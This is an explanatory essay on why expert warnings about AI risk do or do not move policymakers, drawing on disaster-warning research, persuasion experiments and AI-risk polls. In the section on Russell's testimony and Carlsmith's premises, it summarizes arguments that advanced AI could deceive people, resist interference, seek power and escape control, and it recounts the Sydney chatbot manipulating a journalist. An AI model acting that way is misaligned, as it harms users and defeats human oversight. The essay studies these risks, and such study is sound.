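# How expert warnings about AI risk persuade policymakers, and what explanation adds

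## What an expert warning is and how it reaches a decision

Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners have warned legislators and ministers that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. For example, an AI system could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, or a system more capable than its makers could pursue its aims without anyone being able to stop it. Some policymakers have taken up these warnings and others have not, partly because the subject is new and technical. But experts were warning governments about other dangers long before AI. Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how the public responds to warnings of floods, hurricanes and chemical spills, and political scientists have asked similar questions about warnings of war.

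An expert warning is a claim, by someone with special knowledge, that a serious harm may come unless someone acts to prevent it. Solomon (1995), in *Warnings*, likewise says that a warning is meant both to tell people about a future danger and to advise them on reducing their exposure to it. A forecast, such as "AI systems will write most software by 2028", lacks the advice. *The philosophy of warnings*, an essay published by the philosophy magazine IAI, says that a prediction describes what the speaker thinks will happen whatever people do, while a warning points to signs in the present so that people will change course. A recommendation, such as "the ministry should hire more engineers", calls for action without claiming any danger. A complaint is about harm already done, as when a job applicant says that a screening program rejected her unfairly. It becomes a warning if she adds that the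 program will go on rejecting people like her.

The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that a warning transfers some responsibility to people who may never have asked for it. An official who has received a warning letter, for example, can no longer say that nobody told her. The paper adds that recipients may suspect the warner of trying to shift the blame in advance.

### Policymakers and the people who read for them

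A policymaker is anyone who makes public decisions or prepares them, including legislators, ministers, officials, regulators and their staff. Staff matter because legislators don't have time to read everything they receive. Aides open the letters, take the meetings and write the page that the legislator reads before a vote, so often an aide judges a warning first and the legislator sees only the aide's version.

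Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, describe a similar chain in disasters. In a review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency of more than 200 studies of warning systems, they found that information about a hazard changes as each person interprets it and passes it on. Officials can also receive information in a form they cannot use. When Mount St. Helens became active, emergency agencies received raw data on earthquakes and plumes, and they neglected other duties, including warning the public, while they struggled to interpret it. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, local officials received a recommendation to evacuate the area within five miles but did not understand why that distance had been chosen.

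### From hearing to acting

In a 1984 conference paper, *Public Confidence in Local Management Officials*, Sorensen lists six steps from warning to response: people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it concerns them ("personalize" it), decide what to do, and act. Mileti and Sorensen kept this sequence in 1990, but discussed deciding and acting together and added an activity, confirming, that runs alongside all the others. They did not claim that everyone goes through the steps in order; a teenager, for example, may join an evacuation because it gets him out of school.

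An invented case shows where a warning can stop before it reaches a decision. A virologist who tests AI systems for misuse writes to a member of a national legislature. She says that a company plans to release a model in the autumn that can guide a person with no laboratory training through steps in growing a dangerous virus, and that these steps used to require an expert at the bench. She asks the member to propose an amendment to a technology bill requiring an outside laboratory to test such models before release. The committee takes amendments in three weeks.

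Her letter arrives with several hundred others. An intern sees that she lives in another district and sends the standard reply. Nobody who could accept or reject the warning has heard it. Mileti and Sorensen found relatively little research on whether people hear warnings, possibly because researchers take hearing for granted. The research they did find suggested that more people hear a warning when it comes through several channels.

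Suppose that a colleague of the virologist mentions the letter to the aide who handles health, and the aide finds it. He then has to understand it. Mileti and Sorensen use "understanding" to mean whatever meaning a person attaches to a message, right or wrong. When told of a flood, one resident may imagine a wall of water and another a trickle around the ankles. Some people take a 50% chance to mean near certainty, while others think it means unlikely. The aide may picture a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and send the letter to whoever deals with consumer protection.

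If he reads it correctly, he still has to believe it. He telephones the company, whose lobbyist assures him that the model refuses such requests, and then a professor he trusts, who has not seen the tests. This step is called confirming. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that most people respond to a first warning, and perhaps a second and third, by looking for more information, and that they look less when the warning is specific and frequently repeated. In the studies that Sorensen reviewed, people who doubted a source tended to carry on as usual or wait to hear more. He found no support for the idea that they deliberately do the opposite of what the source advises. But the committee meets in three weeks, so waiting may have the same effect as rejecting the warning.

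For a resident in a flood, personalizing a warning means seeing that the water could reach her own house. A legislator has to see that the harm could reach the people she answers to, and also that preventing it is part of her job. The second is easy to miss. She may believe an aide who is convinced by the warning, yet remark that it sounds like a matter for the health ministry. At Buffalo Creek, a mining company had built a reservoir out of slag but did not regard giving the alarm as its role. When the dam failed, no timely alert reached the officials who could have warned the public.

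If the member does see it as her business, she then has to decide whether the amendment is worth the trouble. It will annoy the committee chair, and she will look foolish if the model is released and nothing happens. Officials facing hurricanes have reasoned the same way. Several local governments ordered evacuations for Hurricane Allen that proved unnecessary, then declined to order them for Hurricane Alicia because they feared being wrong again. Mileti and Sorensen found little evidence that a false alarm leads the public to ignore the next warning (the "cry wolf" effect), but officials' fear of a false alarm did change their decisions.

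After a policymaker decides to act on a warning, something can always get in the way. For example, the chair may take the bill off the agenda. Mileti and Sorensen mention a family that has decided to evacuate but still has to find a missing pet.

Small losses at each stage add up to a large one. If there were six stages and a warning had a four-in-five chance of getting through each one it reached, about one warning in four would end in action (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The four-in-five figure is illustrative, and the chances in a real office might be much higher or lower.

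Mileti and Sorensen offered the model as a hypothesis. They assembled it from many separate findings and knew of no study that had measured all its parts together. It also describes the general public. Mileti and Peek (2000) give some reason to extend it, since they hold that people form perceptions in an emergency by the same processes as in any other social event. But the model fits a legislature only loosely. A legislator decides for other people, often over months and while being lobbied, so she has more in common with the mayor who must order an evacuation than with the resident who must leave. There was much less evidence about mayors. Mileti and Sorensen counted about 200 publications on the public's response, but only a few analytical case studies of the organizations that issue warnings, plus some three to four dozen anecdotal histories.

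### What studies count as success

Researchers who test warnings measure outcomes at different stages between hearing a warning and passing a law. Someone who clicks on a link in an email has heard the warning but may not have understood it. A survey answer about the likelihood of a catastrophe records a belief. A public statement goes further, but a legislator risks little by making one, and it doesn't commit her to any particular text. When she votes, she commits to a specific wording on a specific day, under pressure from her party. A law requires a majority of such votes, and many things besides the warning will have shaped it by the time it passes.

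Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the next. Sorensen reports that most studies had found only a slight relationship, if any, between people's attitudes and their behaviour, and that in emergencies people respond mainly to their situation, meaning what they are told, where they are and what is threatening them. He was relying on psychology from around 1970 and writing about the public. A legislator's situation includes colleagues, donors and the timetable, so there is no obvious reason to expect attitudes to predict behaviour any better there.

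Counting lawmakers' alarmed statements about AI can reveal little about the legislation Congress is pursuing, as a hearing in mid-2025 shows. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a session of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which members spoke at length about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require safe AGI. That same week, Congress seemed ready to pursue a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The members who spoke were a small part of the House, and a person can fear AGI and still want one national rule, so the mismatch does not show that anyone was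 insincere.

A no vote also doesn't show that a member disbelieved a warning, since a member may believe it entirely and still vote no. For this reason Chiara De Franco, a political scientist who studies warnings of mass atrocities, wants to judge a warning by what the warner wanted it to achieve. In her essay for Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues' *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022), she writes that a warner may hope to change beliefs about how likely an event is, change attitudes about how much it matters, or bring about preventive measures. This standard is fair to the warner, but a warner with modest goals can meet it every time while the harm still happens, so it makes sense to record later outcomes too.

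Most experiments on persuasion use members of the public, and few use policymakers. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) organized its survey of the empirical evidence around consumers, voters, donors and investors, with no group for people who make public decisions. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018) drew on decades of work on how a message's content, style, length and delivery affect the public's response. Policymakers are harder to study because legislators are few and busy, and an office that discovers it was part of an experiment may ignore later letters. Findings about voters can help an expert understand the pressure a legislator is under, but they apply only by analogy to how she or her aide will read a briefing.

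### The warning-response gap

Specialists in conflict prevention call the failure to act on warnings the "warning-response gap". NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* attributes it partly to design: even robust early-warning systems rarely bring timely political action, and few are connected to a set of measures made for prevention. A more common explanation is that leaders knew what was coming but lacked the will to stop it. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), the political scientist Christoph Meyer became curious about that claim because he met it so often in news coverage of disasters. He wondered why everyone had ignored the warnings if they were so plentiful and so good.

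Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, the opening chapter of their book *Warning about War*, treat the gap as a problem of persuasion. They want to explain why recipients notice and accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Their next chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), breaks a warning down into claims about knowledge, relevance and action, or roughly what is likely to happen, why it matters to the recipient and what the recipient can do. A warning may mix these in any proportion. The virologist's letter had a good deal on what was likely to happen and clearly stated what the recipient could do, but it had almost nothing on why the risk mattered to the recipient, which led to the member's remark about the health ministry.

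Their hardest case is Rwanda, the standard example of a genocide that outsiders could have prevented had they listened. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a later chapter of the book, re-examines the sources that other scholars cite as warnings and finds that most contained no actual warning and gave a more ambiguous picture than those scholars allow. Many were signs, which someone might have turned into a warning. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, had already argued for distinguishing signs from warnings. In AI, a sign would be a worrying test score published without comment in a technical appendix. The chapter attributes the overcount of warnings partly to hindsight bias, in which people who know how events turned out overestimate how clearly the evidence pointed to that outcome. It still holds leaders partly responsible, but concludes that unpersuasive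 warnings were no less of a problem than the lack of will or ability to act.

The way people choose their cases distorts the picture further. An inquiry that works backwards from a disaster will find the warnings that came true but miss the false alarms, because nobody holds an inquiry into a war that never broke out. People therefore remember the ignored warnings that proved right and forget the mistaken ones. Successful warnings are also hard to identify, because a warning that leads a government to prevent the harm leaves much the same record as a false alarm. De Franco's own research drew on seven cases of conflict escalation involving mass atrocities, so it is a poor guide to how often persuasive warnings are wrong. To find that out, someone would have to collect warnings as experts issue them and follow every one. Even this would not yet help with the gravest AI warnings, because the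 harms they describe have not happened and may never happen, so for now policymakers can only judge how good the reasons behind them are.

### Public warnings about AI since 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Few legislators had by then heard such a claim from the people building the technology. By July, a Senate subcommittee was hearing it in person from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei told the senators there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply the missing steps in making biological weapons, and he asked for mandatory safety tests before release. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered aloud whether Congress would do anything. Two years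 later, House members were themselves raising the risk of losing control of AI. Transformer described the mood as more grounded and more durable than in spring 2023, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. In September 2026, company heads were again warning in public.

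## What explanation adds to a warning, and when it changes minds

Suppose two scientists each tell a minister that AI could cause a catastrophe this century, but only the second explains how it might happen, what researchers have seen so far, and what would have to be true for the rest to follow. The minister may believe both scientists or neither. But if she doubts the second, she can ask about the specific step she doubts instead of only saying that she is unconvinced.

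It is harder to say whether the reasons behind a warning will change a policymaker's mind. In some experiments, people shift their estimates a fair amount towards a stranger's number even when it comes with no explanation. In one experiment, politicians who received more evidence relied more on their existing views.

### The parts of an explanation

It helps to divide an explained warning into four parts. The conclusion is the harm the expert expects, and the mechanism is the chain of events that would lead to it. The evidence is the observations that make those events credible, and the assumptions are what the expert takes for granted. At the July 2023 hearing, Russell gave senators all four in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, although he did not label them.

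In a summary at the front, he concluded that nobody currently knows how to control AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect, so building it would risk catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

The mechanism comes much later and has two versions. Russell calls the first the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Engineers give a machine a badly specified, fixed objective, and it pursues what they wrote instead of what they wanted. To achieve that objective, a more intelligent machine could also acquire resources, deceive people and block their attempts to interfere. The second version concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by imitating human writing. People write to sell a product, win an office or persuade someone to marry them, so a model that imitates them may pick up such goals.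 Nobody can look inside the model to find out which ones it has.

As evidence, Russell pointed to social media algorithms that optimize for clicks and, he argued, learn to manipulate their users. He described how Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, spent pages telling a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. He also cited researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery system, which in less than six hours generated forty thousand molecules that it rated more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents. Finally, he quoted an experiment in which chatbots took an hour to give MIT students four potential pandemic pathogens and the names of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders.

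The largest assumption is that someone will build such a machine. Russell thought that more data and computing power would probably not be enough. He listed three breakthroughs that were still missing and said it was very difficult to predict when they would come. To explain why he worried anyway, he told the story of Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in a 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

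The testimony is stronger in some places than in others. The toxic molecules came from an actual experiment. The Sydney example is a single conversation, and the idea that something in it switched on a "marry me" goal is Russell's interpretation. He acknowledged that his claim about social media algorithms relied on theory and simulations, because the companies don't let outsiders run large experiments. One of his examples even counts against the idea that machines can outwit everybody. His own group found that an average player could beat a supposedly superhuman program at the board game Go by adopting an unusual style, and he concluded that such superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory.

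A senator could therefore support Russell's demand to remove from the market any system that gives guidance on biological weapons, and still think the extinction argument too speculative to legislate on. The testimony also quotes the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, which all three witnesses had signed. A senator who read only that sentence could only have accepted or rejected it as a whole.

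### Disagreeing with one step

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes partial disagreement easier still by giving every step a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, with the stated aim of laying out the arguments so that people could debate them productively. The report breaks the worry about losing control of AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold. The last column shows the effect of halving the third probability.

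| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Product if the third premise is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
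| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

Carlsmith's total is about 5%. A reader who thinks engineers will solve the control problem more easily than Carlsmith expects, and so cuts the third premise from 40% to 20%, gets about 2.6%.

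Halving the probability of any other premise would give the same total, but it would point to a different policy. Someone who doubts the first premise thinks the machines are far off and may want the government only to watch for them. Someone who doubts the fifth thinks people would regain control after a disaster, and will care a good deal about whether they have the means to do it. Even someone who sets the fifth premise at zero can't dismiss the argument, because they have still accepted a 13.5% chance of AI systems causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. A reader impressed by recent progress can instead treat the first premise as certain, which raises the total to 7.9%.

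A policymaker who is given just a figure of 5% and thinks it is too high can only offer a lower one, which leaves the two sides nothing to discuss. Separate premises give them something to discuss, and also let other people look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including the claim that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim on real systems without having to settle the overall risk to humanity.

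The numbers are much less certain than they look in the table. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also pointed out that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, which makes 5% too low. He checked the result with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but he didn't consider this much of a test because he was so used to thinking in terms of six.

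In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. A reader who had followed his earlier reasoning and halved his probability for the third premise could not tell whether he had changed his mind about that premise or about something else.

### Why people discount advice

Psychologists have studied what people do with bare numbers for decades. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise her own. Researchers call the result the weight of advice, and they calculate it like this:

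weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the adviser's figure. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. An expert tells her 20%, and she moves to 6%. She has moved 5 of a possible 19 percentage points, so the weight is 5 ÷ 19, or about 0.26.

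This formula can make a person look more stubborn than she is when the probabilities are small. The legislator now thinks a catastrophe is six times as likely as she did before. Measured in doublings, she has moved 60% of the way from 1% to 20%, or about 2.6 doublings out of 4.3. Anyone who compares studies of low-probability risks should check which scale the researchers used.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards one with a neutral description, and 48% towards one who sounded good. If the legislator behaved like these participants, she would move to roughly 7%, 8% or 10% after hearing the expert's estimate of 20%. When two people are equally well informed and form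 their estimates independently, each should generally move about halfway towards the other's estimate, so participants gave most advisers too little weight, though they gave a surprising amount to advisers who sounded bad.

In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people discount advice because they have access to their own justifications but not the adviser's, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* summarizes it. A person remembers the long drive between the two cities but has only a number from the adviser. The aide who read the virologist's letter was in a similar position because he had not seen her test results.

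If this account is right, a warning should carry more weight when the expert gives good reasons for it. The experiments support that only indirectly. In most of them an anonymous adviser gave only an estimate, so they show how people treat advice without reasons but not how much reasons would add. Another explanation, which could also be true, is anchoring, where people stay too close to the first number they thought of. Reasons might do less to change that.

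Bailey and colleagues found that information about the adviser's quality was the only independent predictor of how far people moved toward the advice. Age, gender and culture made no difference. We would expect this if people who cannot see an adviser's reasons judge the adviser instead. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes earlier research in which people took some account of an adviser's reliability and expertise but still often gave good advice too little weight.

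In at least one case, reasons seem to have added nothing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with a justification. Perhaps people who receive an answer to a moral question can easily think of a justification themselves, since they know the usual arguments on both sides. Few legislators could do the same for a claim about how a language model acquires goals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who changed their mind after hearing an explanation did so because of it.

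### Politicians and evidence

Politicians reading about policy have voters, a party and an ideology to consider, unlike participants in an advice experiment estimating the distance between two cities. Two studies of how politicians respond to evidence seem to contradict each other.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States to test how they responded to established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the findings would sometimes be awkward for Republicans and sometimes for Democrats. Officials who saw the evidence moved towards the experts in both their beliefs and their policy preferences, whether or not the findings suited them. The shift appeared both when Lee compared them with officials who had not seen the evidence and when he compared the same officials before and after. Hicks, Bondi and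 colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, re-examined the study and found it almost perfectly replicable. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment with American local officials in which strong evidence also shifted attitudes.

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues wrote to all 2,445 Danish city councillors, and 954 took part. Each councillor saw invented performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and had to say which had done better. The figures took some effort to read, but only one answer was correct. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private. Danish councillors constantly argue about whether private firms should deliver public services, and those who saw the public and private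 labels tended to misread figures that went against their views.

In a further experiment, councillors' existing attitudes influenced their answers more when they received more evidence. The suppliers' relative performance stayed the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, as earlier work had suggested a tipping point beyond which people can no longer ignore information that contradicts them. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes responded in much the same way, and according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the pattern held for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery.

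One difference between the studies is that experts had already interpreted the evidence for Lee's officials, while the Danish councillors had to interpret raw figures alone, so their attitudes could affect their answers. Extra figures would make this easier, since a longer table has more numbers that seem to support the side a reader prefers.

The studies also differ in that Lee measured whether officials moved towards the evidence, while Baekgaard and colleagues measured whether councillors read it correctly. A politician can move towards the evidence without reading it entirely correctly. If a Republican and a Democrat both move closer to the experts' view by the same amount, both have learned something but they are still as far apart as before. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found roughly this in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, which compared American officials with the public.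 The officials knew more of the facts but were just as divided by party about them.

Baekgaard and colleagues deliberately chose a subject that would stir up feelings because their test needed one, but many questions that reach a legislature are duller.

Nobody has run an experiment that changes one of these things at a time, so we don't know which matters most. Still, the first suggests that a scientist who has tested an AI model would do better to tell a committee in a sentence what the results mean, and let the members ask for the data, than to send forty pages of scores. The subject may matter more over time. Political parties have not yet taken sides on claims about what a model can do, but whether the government should control what companies build is close to the question on which the Danish councillors had such trouble interpreting evidence accurately.

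Both studies were surveys, in which a politician can say she has changed her mind without facing any consequences. Neither study involved an unprecedented danger.

### Arguments about AI risk, tested on audiences

Several groups have tested arguments about AI risk on audiences. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that wants the public to know more about threats to humanity's survival, showed 500 American and Dutch adults an article or a video. Its *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but one video featured Elon Musk and the other was about Stephen Hawking's view, so the difference may have been due more to the men's fame than to the format.

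Everyone in the study saw a warning. No comparison group watched something unrelated and then answered the same questions again, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people will change their answer simply because a researcher has asked twice, or because they can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. The Observatory also defined success generously, counting a higher estimate as an effect and an unchanged or lower one as no effect.

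In a more informal poll, two people who had compiled a list of arguments for AI risk tried them on about 500 members of the American public. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. The second estimate was higher for 20% of participants, lower for 15% and unchanged for 65%. Under the Observatory's rule, the arguments would have worked on that 20%, even though the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

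The pollsters also included a dummy argument. They presented it like the others, as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates, and at least two of the real arguments raised them less. In general, how compelling participants found an argument did not closely match how it changed their estimates. One participant, for example, rated an argument four out of five and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

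The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use all the time, did worst. This is probably because the text put experts' estimates at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so giving the experts some weight would have meant lowering their own. Anyone who quotes a number in a warning should know whether it is higher or lower than what the listener already believes.

An earlier, much smaller round of the same poll printed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The sample is tiny, but the format is closer to a legislator's situation, since she will hear from the other side before she votes. The pollsters called the whole exercise small and scrappy, and they did not check it carefully for errors. They also found that estimates changed more often when people used a slider than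 when they typed a number, which is a reason to be wary of small shifts in any survey of this kind.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with bad aims came next. The differences were small, but if they are real, the parts of Russell's testimony about weapons would have been an easier place to start than his King Midas analogy.

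In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. The poll asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

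Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. They could choose only from seven ranges, so the rise in their median estimate from 50% to 70% was a move of one range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

People who already knew more were less likely to go up. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 went up and none went down. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 went up. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none went up and 2 went down. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the objections, although two people are too few to support a conclusion.

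The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and arrived with a median estimate of 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. As in the Observatory's study, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two authors of the paper evaluating his talk. Still, a general wish to please him would not obviously explain why newcomers changed their estimates and experts did not. A simpler explanation is that an argument can add something only for people who have not heard it before.

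A project by the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar result. People who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical debated over a long period, but neither side changed its views much. Further argument did not resolve the reasons for their disagreement, and they had presumably heard the main arguments long before.

A politician's views will therefore probably shift more after the first explanation than after the fifth. A new committee member may never have heard how an AI system could come to resist control, and hearing it may change her view in an afternoon. A member who has sat through ten hearings probably needs new evidence, such as a test result, rather than the same argument again. This is an extrapolation, because all these studies were of members of the public or experts, not politicians. None of the studies measured how long the changes lasted.

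### Detail that persuades and detail that is wrong

Adding facts and figures may not make a case more convincing, though experts often assume it does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to change the minds of 19,145 people about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to persuade with information. The instruction to use information made no difference overall, but it helped some systems and hurt others. In the later experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 won over a net of about 20 in every 100 participants with the plain instruction and 11 with the informative one, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 17 to about 20. Two earlier studies had found that information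 helped.

The researchers then had another AI model score 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Calls to action, such as telling someone to ring her state representative this week, had the strongest link to opinion change. Each extra point for calls to action was associated with a shift of about 0.38 points on a five-point measure of agreement. Chatbots that admitted uncertainty or mentioned trade-offs did slightly worse, by about 0.12 points.

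These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already begun to agree, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The conversations were also about familiar issues, on which most Americans have opinions and have heard plenty of numbers. But if hedging does make experts less persuasive, they may have to choose between persuading people and informing them fully, because a good explanation includes its assumptions, which Russell and Carlsmith both stated at length.

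Detail can also persuade when it is false. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He supported the warning with recordings of intercepted conversations, labelled satellite photographs, and drawings of trucks that he said were mobile laboratories for making germs. Many American commentators who had been undecided said he had convinced them. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and inspectors later searched the country and found no stockpiles. The main source for the mobile laboratories, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made them up.

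Each detail Powell described was one more thing that had to be true, so it made his whole account less likely. Detail can make an account seem more likely to a listener, though, because someone who can draw the truck appears to know about it. Likewise, an AI scenario that names the laboratory, the month and the model will be more vivid than Carlsmith's six premises, but less likely to happen as described.

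The speech did not persuade France or Russia, which still wanted the inspections to continue, and the Council never passed a resolution authorizing the war. Powell had shown photographs of a munitions depot and presented the activity there as a clean-up before an inspection. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors and whose team knew the site, told the Council that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He could say this because Powell had shown the photographs. An official who hears that an AI model can help make a pathogen can likewise ask which test showed it and who ran it, if the person giving the warning is free to answer.

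## Unexplained warnings and withheld reasons

Experts who warn about AI often cannot explain their reasons, or choose not to. A policymaker who receives an unexplained warning usually can't tell from the text why the reasons are missing. She needs to find out, because her options depend on the cause.

Experts may leave their reasons out of a warning simply to keep it short, so that more people will read or sign it. They would gladly explain, so a policymaker only has to ask. When the reasons come from intelligence reports, only people with a security clearance may hear them, and the policymaker may have to request a closed briefing. Other reasons are too dangerous to publish. A biologist who explained exactly how an AI model had helped her alter a virus would be giving away the method. The policymaker only needs to know whether the test was sound, and another biologist can check that. An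 engineer who is worried about a company's products may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids him to describe them. A legislature can summon him to testify, or change the law on such agreements.

People sometimes infer a warning when nobody has given one. In July 2026 Chris Fall resigned after three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had provided a reason. Something he saw may have alarmed Fall, or he may have disliked the job. Someone who already fears AI will find the first explanation more natural, but Fall made no claim about any harm, so his resignation is not evidence of one.

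Anyone can claim to have reasons they are not allowed to disclose, including people who have none. A policymaker who cannot see the reasons therefore has to decide how much to trust the person giving the warning, and may decide differently the fifth time than the first.

### The colour-coded terror alert

For nine years the US government warned the country about terrorism while mostly keeping its reasons secret. The Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002, had five colour-coded levels of risk, from green for low to red for severe. The level was normally yellow. When the government raised it to orange, police chiefs and governors knew that Washington considered the risk of an attack high, but they often did not know what kind of attack to expect, or where or when.

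For *Homeland Security* (2004), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, surveyed 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about three orange alerts in 2003. Of those that answered, 18 of 25 agencies and 32 of 41 states said that a lack of threat information had made it hard to respond. In the December alert, only eight agencies received any information about timing, though 24 of the 25 said it would have helped them decide what to do.

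Officials who received alerts without specifics guessed how to respond. One agency did not know which of its buildings were at risk, so it tightened security at all of them. Another kept its extra measures in place for a week after the alert ended because nobody had told it whether Washington, D.C., was still in danger. One local government did nothing because it had not heard of any particular target. Some officials complained of "code-orange alert fatigue", meaning that extra security drained their resources if it lasted more than a few days.

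Many local officials learned of an alert from the news before the Department of Homeland Security told them. When residents called for details, the officials had none to give.

GAO's auditors acknowledged that the government had a reason for its secrecy, since terrorists who read a specific warning can change their target. They also pointed out that the government sometimes has nothing specific to share. A police chief who saw an orange alert could not tell whether the department was withholding details of a plot or had only a vague suspicion.

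Shapiro and Cohen argued in *Color Bind* (2007) that a government can persuade people to pay for protection against a threat either by sharing specific information or by earning enough confidence that people will act on its word. They thought the US colour-coded terrorism alert system did neither, because its designers assumed that the public would trust the national leadership and provided no means of winning that trust back.

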